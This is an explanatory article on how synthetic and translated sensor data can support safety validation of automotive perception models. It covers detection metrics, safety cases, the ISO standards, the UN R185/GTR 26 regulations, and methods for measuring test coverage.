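# Using synthetic and translated sensor data to validate automotive perception safety

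## Synthetic sensor data and the argument for using it in safety validation

Synthetic sensor data are camera images, lidar points or radar signals generated by a computer instead of recorded by a physical sensor. The computer either simulates a scene and the sensor that observes it, or runs a neural network trained on real recordings. Developers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems use such data to train and test the software that interprets the car's surroundings. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which include a shared method for validating these systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer has to back its safety claims with evidence, and it is an open question how much of that evidence can be synthetic.

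### What a perception model does and how engineers score it

A car that brakes or steers by itself needs a description of what is around it. Cameras supply images, lidar uses reflected laser pulses to build a cloud of points in space, and radar does something similar with radio waves. The perception model is the trained software that converts these measurements into objects, lanes and free space. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular design in which the perception model's output goes to a planner, which chooses a path, and then to a controller, which steers and brakes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that some newer "end-to-end" systems learn to drive without explicit perception tasks. Explicit outputs are easier to test because an engineer can compare them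 with a reference answer, called the label.

For object detection, the label is usually a box around each pedestrian, car or cyclist. The model's predicted boxes rarely match these labels exactly, so engineers need a rule for when a prediction counts as correct. They usually base it on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box *D* and the true box *G*, divided by the total area they cover.

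$$IoU = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size shifted 10 pixels sideways overlaps it by 3,000 pixels. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds, so this prediction would pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.7.

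A prediction above the threshold is a true positive (TP). A prediction that matches no object well enough is a false positive (FP), or false detection, and an object without a detection is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Both depend on a confidence cut-off. The model assigns a confidence value to every box, and engineers discard boxes below a cut-off they choose. A lower cut-off finds more pedestrians but also lets through more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP across object classes. An AP of 1 means that at some cut-off the model finds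 every object with no false detections.

A false positive in these scores does not always mean that the car would be wrong to brake. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. In one of their test images, the detector found the pedestrian but drew the box too small, for an IoU of 0.3. This was scored as a false positive, even though braking would have been the right response. The team reserved the term "ghost braking" for the error that matters on the road, braking for something that is not a pedestrian.

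A high average score can also hide a dangerous miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene with nine objects, in which the detector found five and reported no false ones, giving 100% precision and 56% recall. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit, and the paper's safety score, which accounts for speed and the likely severity of a collision, drops to zero. Ordinary recall counts missing the cyclist the same as missing a car that is 50 metres behind and driving away, which Gamerdinger and colleagues note does no harm.

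### The operational design domain and the safety case

A safety claim for a driving system covers only its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light, traffic and speeds for which engineers designed the system. The ISO 14812 vocabulary gives the example of a feature designed only for access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. SMIRK has a narrower ODD, limited to single-lane country roads on a clear day with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

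A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its ODD. It breaks a general claim down into requirements that can be checked. *The missing link* (2021) cites an example in which the car must stop when a pedestrian is crossing, and one resulting requirement is that the perception component locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. Test results are part of the evidence that the model meets such requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely used template for machine-learning safety cases, also requires developers to argue that the data and the training process were adequate.

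SMIRK has a complete safety case of this kind that uses only synthetic images. Borg and colleagues required the detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce no more than one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. On the images set aside for final verification, the detector alone missed 0.18% but produced about two false positives per thousand, which was over the limit. The team then added a second network that rejects input unlike the training data. False positives fell to 0.15 per thousand and misses rose to 3.2%, which met both requirements. The team deliberately accepted more misses to reduce false positives, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself for no reason.

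### Four kinds of synthetic data

Suppose a developer wants to test a camera-based detector on a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night. The developer can obtain the image in four ways without recording it.

Rendered data come from a 3D scene. A script places a road, a street lamp and a pedestrian in the scene and gives the asphalt the reflectance of a wet surface. A graphics engine then computes the light that reaches a virtual camera. A sensor model, the part of the simulator that imitates a particular camera, lidar or radar, turns that light into pixels. Because the simulator stores the pedestrian's exact position, it can export the label with the image.

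Translated data start from a real or rendered image. For example, a neural network can make a daytime recording of a pedestrian on a dry road look like a rainy night. The pedestrian should stay in the same place, so the developer reuses the original label.

Generated data doesn't require a source image. The developer gives a network a layout, such as a road with a pedestrian-shaped region in the middle, and perhaps a text description such as "wet street, night". The network produces an image to match, and the layout serves as its label. Many of these networks are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Others, called world models, can continue a video from its earlier frames.

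Reconstructed data need a real recording of roughly the right scene. For example, if a test car has recorded a pedestrian while driving past on a wet night, a network learns a 3D model of the scene from that recording and computes how it would have looked from elsewhere, such as from the higher camera of a lorry. Engineers carry the original label over to the new viewpoint.

Under the definition that Lambertenghi and colleagues use, an image is synthetic even if a network learned its whole appearance from real measurements. An unaltered recording is still real sensor data when it is replayed through a detector on an office computer.

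### Training, searching and claiming

Test fleets seldom record a pedestrian stepping onto a dark, wet road, and no one can responsibly stage the scene with a real person at 70 km/h. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that road testing would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and a software change can require fresh evidence. A simulator can run many such pedestrian scenes in parallel. Rendered scenes also come with more precise labels than a human annotator could produce, such as the outline of a dark coat against dark asphalt. The developer can also repeat a scene with only the coat changed, although some simulators give different results on repeated runs.

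How good synthetic data must be depends on how the developer uses them, and discussions of such data often fail to distinguish between three uses.

Flaws in synthetic data matter least when the data is used for training. The developer adds synthetic night scenes to the real training images, then tests the trained model on real recordings. Crude synthetic images may still improve the model, and if they make it worse, the test can reveal that.

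Searching for failures requires more of the data. The developer runs a trained model through thousands of variants of the wet-road scene and looks for those in which it misses the pedestrian. Engineers can then try to reproduce a miss on a test track with a dummy, or look for similar recordings. Some misses will come from flaws in the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these false alarms, and investigating them wastes effort. The data must therefore be realistic enough for a fair share of the misses to be genuine. The data need not match the mix of scenes in real traffic, and a sensible search will concentrate on difficult ones.

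Using synthetic data to show that failures are rare enough differs from using it to search for failures, because the evidence is mostly tests that the detector passed. Developers don't follow up those passes on a test track. If simulated night scenes are easier than real ones, the tests create what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and the results don't reveal the problem. The proportion of failures also matters. If the detector misses 30 of 1,000 synthetic pedestrians on wet roads, a developer searching for failures has 30 cases to investigate. But the miss rate is of little use as an estimate of risk until the developer knows how often such scenes occur on the road and whether the detector would miss about as many with a real camera.

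*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes a measure for this last use called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which requires the failure estimate from synthetic data to lie within a set margin of the estimate from real data, at a stated level of confidence. The paper cautions that two estimates can be close even when the failures behind them are very different. A simulator might therefore get the overall failure rate about right but poorly predict which scenes are dangerous, which complicates any ranking of the three uses.

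### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for resting a safety claim on synthetic tests runs as follows.

1. Coverage: the tests span the relevant conditions.
2. Fidelity: the data resemble what the real sensor would deliver, in the respects that matter to the model.
3. Correct labels: the reference answers match the images.
4. Independence: the tests do not share the blind spots of the training data.
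5. Transfer: results on these data bound the failure rate on the road.

Conclusion: perception is safe enough in its ODD.

For the wet-road scene, the "relevant conditions" in the coverage premise include the amount of water, the position of the lamps, the pedestrian's clothing, speed and direction, and combinations of all these. Borg and colleagues varied six factors in their pedestrian braking tests, which gave 2,430 combinations, and ran 25 scenarios chosen so that every pair of values occurred at least once. Coverage also includes scenes without a pedestrian that contain something that could trigger a false detection. SMIRK's simulated world contains only what is scripted, and Borg and colleagues consider how to specify such negative examples an open question.

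Whether the fidelity premise holds depends on the model being tested. A puddle reflection that looks wrong to people might make no difference to a detector, while a slight error in the noise in dark areas, invisible to people, might change its output. One way to check is a paired test, which runs the model on real and synthetic versions of the same scene. The premise has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker requires the model's outputs to agree. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue for the stronger, which also requires the model to reach its output from the same evidence. They describe a steering model that produces the same steering angle in both versions of a scene but relies on lane boundaries in one and on spurious patterns in the sky in the other.

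The premise of correct labels requires each label to match its image. Simulators export labels automatically, but a network that alters or invents the image can break that match. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that translation without explicit constraints on content may remove a pedestrian or shift lane boundaries. The old label would then mark a pedestrian who is no longer there, and the test would record a miss where the detector was right. Exact labels can also cause problems. In the SMIRK image with the undersized prediction, Borg and colleagues suspected that a single visible pixel of the pedestrian had stretched the true box far below the arm.

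Verification data can be independent of training data in several ways. Borg and colleagues kept their verification images out of training, used different pedestrian figures in the two sets, and gave verification to engineers who had not helped develop the model. But both sets came from the same simulator, which drew skin, cloth and asphalt the same way in each. The independence premise as stated also applies to the simulator, because a test cannot show that the model never learned something if that thing is missing from both the training and test images.

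The first four premises concern the tests, and the transfer premise connects the test results to real driving. It requires the synthetic failure rate to support an upper bound on the real failure rate at a stated confidence, though the two rates need not be equal. The conclusion then holds only inside the ODD. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) cautions that a quantitative argument can overestimate safety if it ignores the quality of the test data or the effect of using a component outside its intended scope.

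Two of the five premises, fidelity and transfer, are easier to meet in SMIRK's own safety case. SMIRK operates only in the simulator that produced its test images, so the images do not have to match those from a real camera, and results only have to transfer from one set of simulated scenes to another. Borg and colleagues state that no one should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real-world systems, and the parts of the safety case on data management and deployment to change the most.

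## What the standards and regulations ask for as evidence of coverage

Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's limits on misses and false detections themselves and chose which conditions to test. A manufacturer with a real product has to justify such choices to customers, courts or an approval authority, and usually does so by following published standards. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The two United Nations regulations that countries voted on in June 2026 have more legal force, though how much varies by country.

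### ISO 26262: faults

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. If a memory error freezes the camera image, for example, the car may keep driving as though the road were still empty. Engineers rate each such hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could regain control. The resulting Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, determines how rigorous development and testing must be. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the standard also encourages explicit safety cases, with a traceable link from each requirement to its tests.

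ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for hardware, such as fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours of operation at ASIL D. For software, it recommends measuring how much of the program the tests execute, such as the share of branches taken. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which carries out nearly the same multiplications for every image. A handful of daytime photographs can execute all of the network's code without testing how it performs on wet roads at night. The standard has no rules on what training or test images should show, whether real or synthetic, and it treats a simulator only as a software tool that may need qualification.

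### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian on a wet road even when every component works as its engineers intended. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It distinguishes a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system, from a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the scene that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. For example, if a detector relies heavily on the contrast between a person's legs and the road, that reliance is a functional insufficiency, and a street lamp reflected in wet asphalt could be a triggering condition.

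The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for a pedestrian detector.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a dry road in daylight, which the team has tested and the detector handles | Area 4: a carnival costume that nobody thought of and the detector handles anyway |
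| **Hazardous** | Area 2: lamp reflections on wet asphalt, which the team knows can hide a pedestrian | Area 3: a pedestrian behind the spray from a lorry, which nobody thought of and the detector misses |

Developers can shrink Area 2 by improving the detector or by excluding the condition from the ODD. To shrink Area 3, they first have to find what is in it, and synthetic data suit that search well. ASAM, an industry association for simulation and test standards, describes one search method in *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*. The method, based on ISO 21448, explores and generates new scenarios and adds them to a pool of known ones that other tests can use.

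It is harder to show that whatever remains in Area 3 is small, because nobody can list its contents. Under ISO 21448, the developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for instance no more than one unjustified emergency braking per 100,000 hours of driving. The developer then sets a validation target, the amount and kind of testing that would show the criterion is met. Long test drives, randomised tests and simulation can all contribute. The standard prescribes neither the criterion nor the target, but the developer must justify both.

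Simulation can only partly meet such a target. A randomised simulator may well generate a dangerous combination of rain, lamp position and clothing that no engineer foresaw, but it cannot produce spray from a lorry unless someone has modelled spray. A test car will eventually encounter that spray when it drives behind a lorry in the rain.

Developers also have much freedom in how they fill in the clauses of ISO 21448. One example is *When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on AI models that drive and explain their decisions in text. For each type of scenario, it finds the level of disturbance at which the error in the planned path first exceeds a 15% limit, then measures how often the resulting failures are severe. The paper enters this threshold as an attribute of the ODD and as a triggering condition, and it uses the threshold and the severity rate together as the criterion for acceptable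 risk. Passing manoeuvres and stop signals had the same threshold, but the failures were mild in one case and severe in the other. A developer who reported only the threshold would have treated them alike, and ISO 21448 would not have prevented this. The standard does not set the 15% limit either.

### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both earlier standards to AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO already lists it as due for revision. Manufacturers should not expect it to set numerical limits. According to the introduction, included in the free preview of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification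 instead offers principles from which each project builds its own safety argument.

The rules on data in ISO/PAS 8800 are more concrete. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, reproduces them in a guide for the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). Developers must define a lifecycle for every dataset, from gathering and creating the data to verifying, validating and maintaining it. They must be able to repeat steps when the safety requirements change or problems appear after deployment. The lifecycle must include a safety analysis that looks for insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. If the analysis finds, say, almost no data from wet roads at night, the dataset requirements must specify a countermeasure.

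Developers must also trace every dataset requirement to a safety requirement for the AI. If a team orders 10,000 rendered night scenes, it must be able to show which safety requirement they serve. This is especially useful for synthetic data, because a simulator makes it easy to produce large numbers of images that serve no safety requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800 further requires developers to identify the safety-related properties their data should have. Hawkins works with four.

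- Relevance is how well the data represent the vehicle's sensors and its operating environment. For synthetic data, this is largely the fidelity premise.
- Accuracy concerns the labels. One of the example requirements is that each box contain the entire sign, including any part that something else hides.
- Balance is about having enough examples of each class, especially rare ones that matter for safety.
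- Completeness is the extent to which the data contain all the conditions that could affect the model, for every class. It is the closest of the four to coverage.

Hawkins also addresses independence, which is not on this list, by having people outside the development team create the verification data at the testing stage.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests to have pass/fail criteria and to "adequately verify" the safety requirements within the range of inputs that developers specified for the system, but it gives no figure for what is adequate. Its chapter on verification and validation includes a section on virtual and physical testing, so it allows for evidence that does not come from the road.

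### From missed stop signs to 1,728 combinations

Hawkins' main example, a camera-based traffic sign detector, shows how a developer can derive a coverage requirement from a safety requirement. The developer starts with the whole vehicle, using a safety analysis to determine how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss and the car passed 200 signs, for example, that probability would be 1 in 200.

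The camera captures each sign in many successive frames, so the car doesn't need to detect it in every one. The system's designers decide how many detections the car needs before it acts. They also work out how far away it must detect the sign to stop comfortably, given its top speed and poor road conditions. The first safety requirement is therefore that the detector find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Two others limit false detections and require the detector to locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

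The 95% is an average over frames, so it does not distinguish scattered misses from clustered ones. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will hardly ever miss a sign in every frame where it appears, but one that misses every frame in heavy fog can also score above 95% if fog is rare enough in the test data. The developer therefore has to specify the conditions in which the detector must work, in addition to its required overall performance.

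Hawkins does this in two further requirements. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and it must do so across six features of the environment. The example distinguishes four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare conditions, three levels of ambient light, three degrees to which something obscures the sign, and three degrees of damage to it. The completeness requirement follows from these. The developer must obtain data for each viable combination, and before anyone removes the impossible ones there are

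$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728.$$

An assessor can follow this derivation from missed stop signs to a list of images, but several of the steps are judgements. Hawkins notes that the developer has to justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the three safety requirements, which involves relating overlap between boxes in an image to distance on the road. The number of combinations depends on how finely the developer divides each feature, and a fifth level of rain would raise it to 2,160. The requirement also doesn't specify how many images each combination needs, so, read literally, it could be met with one image of each.

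The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, recorded on German roads. Covering every combination for every class would take 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. Fewer are needed in practice because some combinations are impossible, and Hawkins removes signs that do not occur in Britain and merges rare classes. Ordinary recordings are still unlikely to cover all the remaining combinations, and the analysis in the example shows too few images with heavy rain.

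The developer uses synthetic data to fill in the missing combinations. Simple mathematical models add fog to existing images, and generative AI adds rain and glare. Someone then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. The developer can then count those combinations as covered, but a spot check is fairly weak support for relying on these images, because rain that looks right to an inspector may not affect the detector as real rain would.

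Hawkins also uses altered images in the final verification. The verification set contains extra images from the extremes of each feature and combinations that are difficult for human drivers or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where no real image is available, the developer alters an existing one. Fog gets particular attention because it is hard for the sensor, and the developer has to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. In the example, the developer adds increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen model keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. That result can't be compared with a human driver's performance until someone establishes what visibility on a real road a setting of 0.5 corresponds to. Using the same haze formula for the training images would also weaken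 the independence premise.

Developers also have to show that real recordings are relevant. The German images came from a different camera than the target vehicle's, but Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras perform comparably and the images have the same resolution. A developer who uses a simulated camera has to make the same kind of argument and account for more differences.

### ISO 34505 and UL 4600: scenarios and safety cases

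ISO 34505, published in 2025, is a voluntary standard that covers whole driving scenarios rather than images. It applies to systems at Level 3 and above on the usual scale of driving automation, which take over the entire driving task at least some of the time. According to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard sets out a method for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. For example, to turn the scenario "a pedestrian crosses a wet road at night" into a test case, engineers add an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, an expected result and the platform on which to run the test.

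The platform can be a simulator, which is where synthetic data would be used. The standard's criteria for judging test cases include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the requirements and the operational domain. The standard's scope sets no minimum values for these criteria. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, also defines coverage criteria and how to measure coverage, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

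### The legal status of the two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, held two votes on rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules were identical but fell under two international agreements whose memberships only partly overlap. The 1958 Agreement's version is UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), and the 1998 Agreement's is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

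R185 is meant for places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* names the European Union, Japan and South Korea as examples. An approval from one participating country is valid in the others, so the evidence behind it also matters outside the country that granted it.

Despite the June vote, R185 is still a draft in early December 2026. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, at the end of January 2027. Even then, it will not apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it does not yet intend to apply it. UN News wrote in June that the regulation would probably enter into force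 in about a month, which was too early. According to CTV News, the secretary of the working party that prepared the rules expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

GTR 26, by contrast, imposes nothing on a manufacturer until a country puts all or part of it into national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that the vote establishes a global technical regulation, but each country must then begin its own process for adopting it. A country that decides it cannot do so informs WP.29 in writing and gives the reason.

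China has published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents. China's representative at the UN said in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions. The United States has so far taken a looser approach. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

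### Coverage in R185 and GTR 26

Both texts apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their ODD, so they do not apply to driver assistance. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* is the most detailed public commentary on their coverage provisions and quotes the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

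Foretellix uses the Annex 7 definition of coverage, which is the degree to which the scenarios include the driving situations needed to validate the requirements. A manufacturer can measure coverage both for the scenarios used in the tests and for the driving abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them. The distinction matters for perception because a thousand variants of the wet-road scene may give excellent coverage of inputs, but none of them will show that the car can brake for a pedestrian if the pedestrian always stays on the pavement.

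The manufacturer must document how it identifies and generates scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid or mitigate a crash, and failures such as the loss of a sensor. Foretellix cites this provision as paragraph 5.3.2.13, which appears to be its number in GTR 26. The equivalent in R185 should be 7.3.2.13, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) pairs paragraph 5.3.1.3 of the GTR with 7.3.1.3 of the UN regulation. The next paragraph, 7.3.2.14, requires the selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including those in which the system must fall back to a safe response. It also requires the manufacturer to use suitable techniques to explore the range of possible values for parameters such as speed and distance.

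Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) of R185 comes closest to requiring a number. The manufacturer's test plans must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. R185 does not set the targets itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes the draft GTR as a safety-case framework without a single bright-line performance metric. The overall benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", which a manufacturer would have to turn into its own figures.

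Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion because paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) makes it a condition for judging a safety case to be robust. However, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said when presenting the texts in March 2026 that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The two accounts are compatible because an authority can reject a safety case for insufficient coverage but will have to decide for itself how much coverage is enough.

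The most important provision for synthetic data is probably paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, which requires assessors to check that virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case. Simulation is an accepted source of evidence, and no one type of test has to cover the whole ODD. A manufacturer could simulate thousands of pedestrians on wet roads, stage a few of the scenes on a track with a dummy, and use road tests to check how the system handles ordinary rain. Foretellix asserts that under R185 "miles driven is not evidence". That is hard to reconcile with a provision that counts road tests towards coverage, though distance alone would clearly not be enough.

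The quoted provisions count scenarios, and a scenario can be "virtual" without containing any synthetic sensor data. Many simulators can skip the camera and give the planner a perfect list of the objects around the car. Such a test may show that the car would brake for a pedestrian on that list, but it provides no evidence that the detector would find the pedestrian. It could still fill the same cell in a table of ODD conditions as a test that ran the detector. To support a claim about perception with combined coverage, a manufacturer would need to record which virtual tests ran the perception model and on what kind of data.

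Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a companion text that explains the provisions, including those on the credibility of simulation, and gives examples. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a paper the United Kingdom submitted in September 2026 found requirements in R185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. A new workshop on implementation first met in October. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would name coverage assessment under ISO 34502 and test cases under ISO 34505 as possible sources of evidence, which would give those voluntary standards more weight in regulatory practice.

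None of these documents, voluntary or legal, contains a figure for how much of an ODD the tests must cover. The developer divides the ODD into conditions, decides what a test must do to cover each one, sets the target and defends all three choices. Two manufacturers with the same detector and the same test images could therefore report different coverage. One might divide rain into four levels and find heavy rain missing, while the other might distinguish only wet from dry and find no gap.

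## How coverage is measured, and what a simulator can cover

A coverage figure is the fraction of items on a list, drawn up by the developer, that occur in the tests. The items can be ODD conditions, combinations of conditions, scenarios, known hazards or the units inside the perception model.

### Single conditions and combinations

Coverage of ODD parameters is the share of listed values that occur in at least one test. Hawkins' traffic sign example has 21 such values across six features, and four well-chosen images could include them all. Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the detector was tested in heavy rain in the dark, because the only image with heavy rain might come from midday.

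Combinatorial coverage deals with this problem. The developer picks a number *t* and lists every combination of values for every group of *t* factors. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) gives the usual definition:

$$C_t = \frac{\text{t-way combinations that occur in the tests}}{\text{all possible t-way combinations}}$$

With *t* = 2 this is pairwise coverage. Each test contains many pairs, so a small set of tests can include them all. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied this at Bosch to a scene in which a child runs across a junction. They described the scene with ten factors, such as time of day, fog, road surface and the child's contrast with the background. The factors have 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 once a rule excludes wet or icy roads without reflections. These contain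 only 321 valid pairs of values, and a free tool called PICT covered them all with 21 tests. By comparison, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 missed about three.

The case for testing only pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies, including some of spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors came from one input or from two inputs interacting. It's less clear that this carries over to neural networks, whose output can change after a tiny change to the image. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that this brittleness makes it hard to argue that sampled scenarios cover the ODD sufficiently, though it also describes combinatorial testing as a way to keep the number of tests manageable. Full pairwise coverage shows that each pair of conditions appeared in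 at least one image. The detector could still fail on another image with the same description, or only when three conditions coincide.

A low coverage figure can also be misleading. Gladisch and colleagues applied the method to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs, using the presence or absence of 34 kinds of object or region as factors. The training images contained 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%. One gap was real, since no validation image showed a tunnel. But several missing pairs involved labels, such as the recording car, that had the same value throughout the dataset. Filling those gaps would raise the figure without making the test harder.

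### Scenarios, hazards and neurons

Scenario coverage counts driving situations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) points out that an ODD describes where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there, so a list of ODD conditions is not a complete target for testing. The paper, from the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, lists 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes and turning left across traffic. Combining each behaviour with the ODD parameters produces families of scenarios.

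Full coverage of those families would show that the vehicle had to perform every listed behaviour under every listed condition. It would show much less about perception, because one entry on the list, avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, includes people of every size, posture and style of dress. Shinde and colleagues offer their list as an illustration and say that behaviours can be grouped in many other ways.

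To identify triggering conditions, a developer can start from CV-HAZOP, a checklist described in *test data for dependable computer vision applications*. It came from a systematic risk analysis and has over 1,000 entries for conditions that might disrupt a vision system. Developers can use it to compare test sets and find gaps in them. Full coverage would mean that every hazard on the checklist appears in the test data. The entries are only potentially relevant, so the list does not show that a particular detector is sensitive to them or that nothing else would disturb it.

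Other measures track activity inside the perception model. A neural network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Researchers proposed it as a counterpart to measuring which statements in a program have run. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) reviews this measure and its refinements, one of which checks how the network builds complex features from simple ones. He finds that they can point to systematic errors but do not establish that the model works as it should in its domain. A model can reach full neuron coverage and still give wrong outputs in every test. With synthetic images, a rendering fault that activates a previously idle neuron raises the score just as a real hazard would.

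### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

None of these measures accounts for how common a condition is. Wiesbrock shows why that matters with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same program's accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the opposite mix, and 90.7% with Germany's mix of about four cats for every three dogs.

The same thing happens with road conditions. If fog has four levels and the tests include each equally often, a quarter of the images show the thickest fog, even though drivers rarely encounter it. The detector's pass rate therefore does not estimate how often it will succeed on the road. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing for this reason.

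Wiesbrock's alternative attaches probabilities to a structured description of the ODD. Developers state how often each value occurs on its own and add rules for how factors depend on one another, for example that warm days are more likely in summer. An algorithm combines these into a joint distribution. Testers draw test cases from this distribution and calculate how many they need for a given quality target and confidence level. His detailed example is obstacle detection for trains.

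Full exposure-weighted coverage would support a statement about average performance, as long as the frequencies are right, but it gives little information about rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one scene out of 100,000, a representative sample of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

Gladisch and colleagues, by contrast, want every known, relevant effect in the test set and care about each individual result rather than an aggregate. This suits a developer searching for failures, but one who wants to claim that failures are rare also needs Wiesbrock's probabilities. Reweighting the results of a pairwise suite usually won't support that claim, because a few dozen tests include too few images of each condition.

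### Eight factors and a ninth

Suppose a developer describes a pedestrian crossing with eight factors: rain, water on the road, fog, street lighting, and the pedestrian's clothing, posture, distance and degree of concealment. Each has four values. The number of complete combinations is

$$4^8 = 65{,}536,$$

but the number of pairs of values is only

$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 28 \times 16 = 448.$$

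Each test covers 28 of the 448 pairs, so the developer needs at least 16 tests to cover them all. A standard experimental design does it with 32 tests, which are 0.05% of the possible combinations, and the developer can then truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage.

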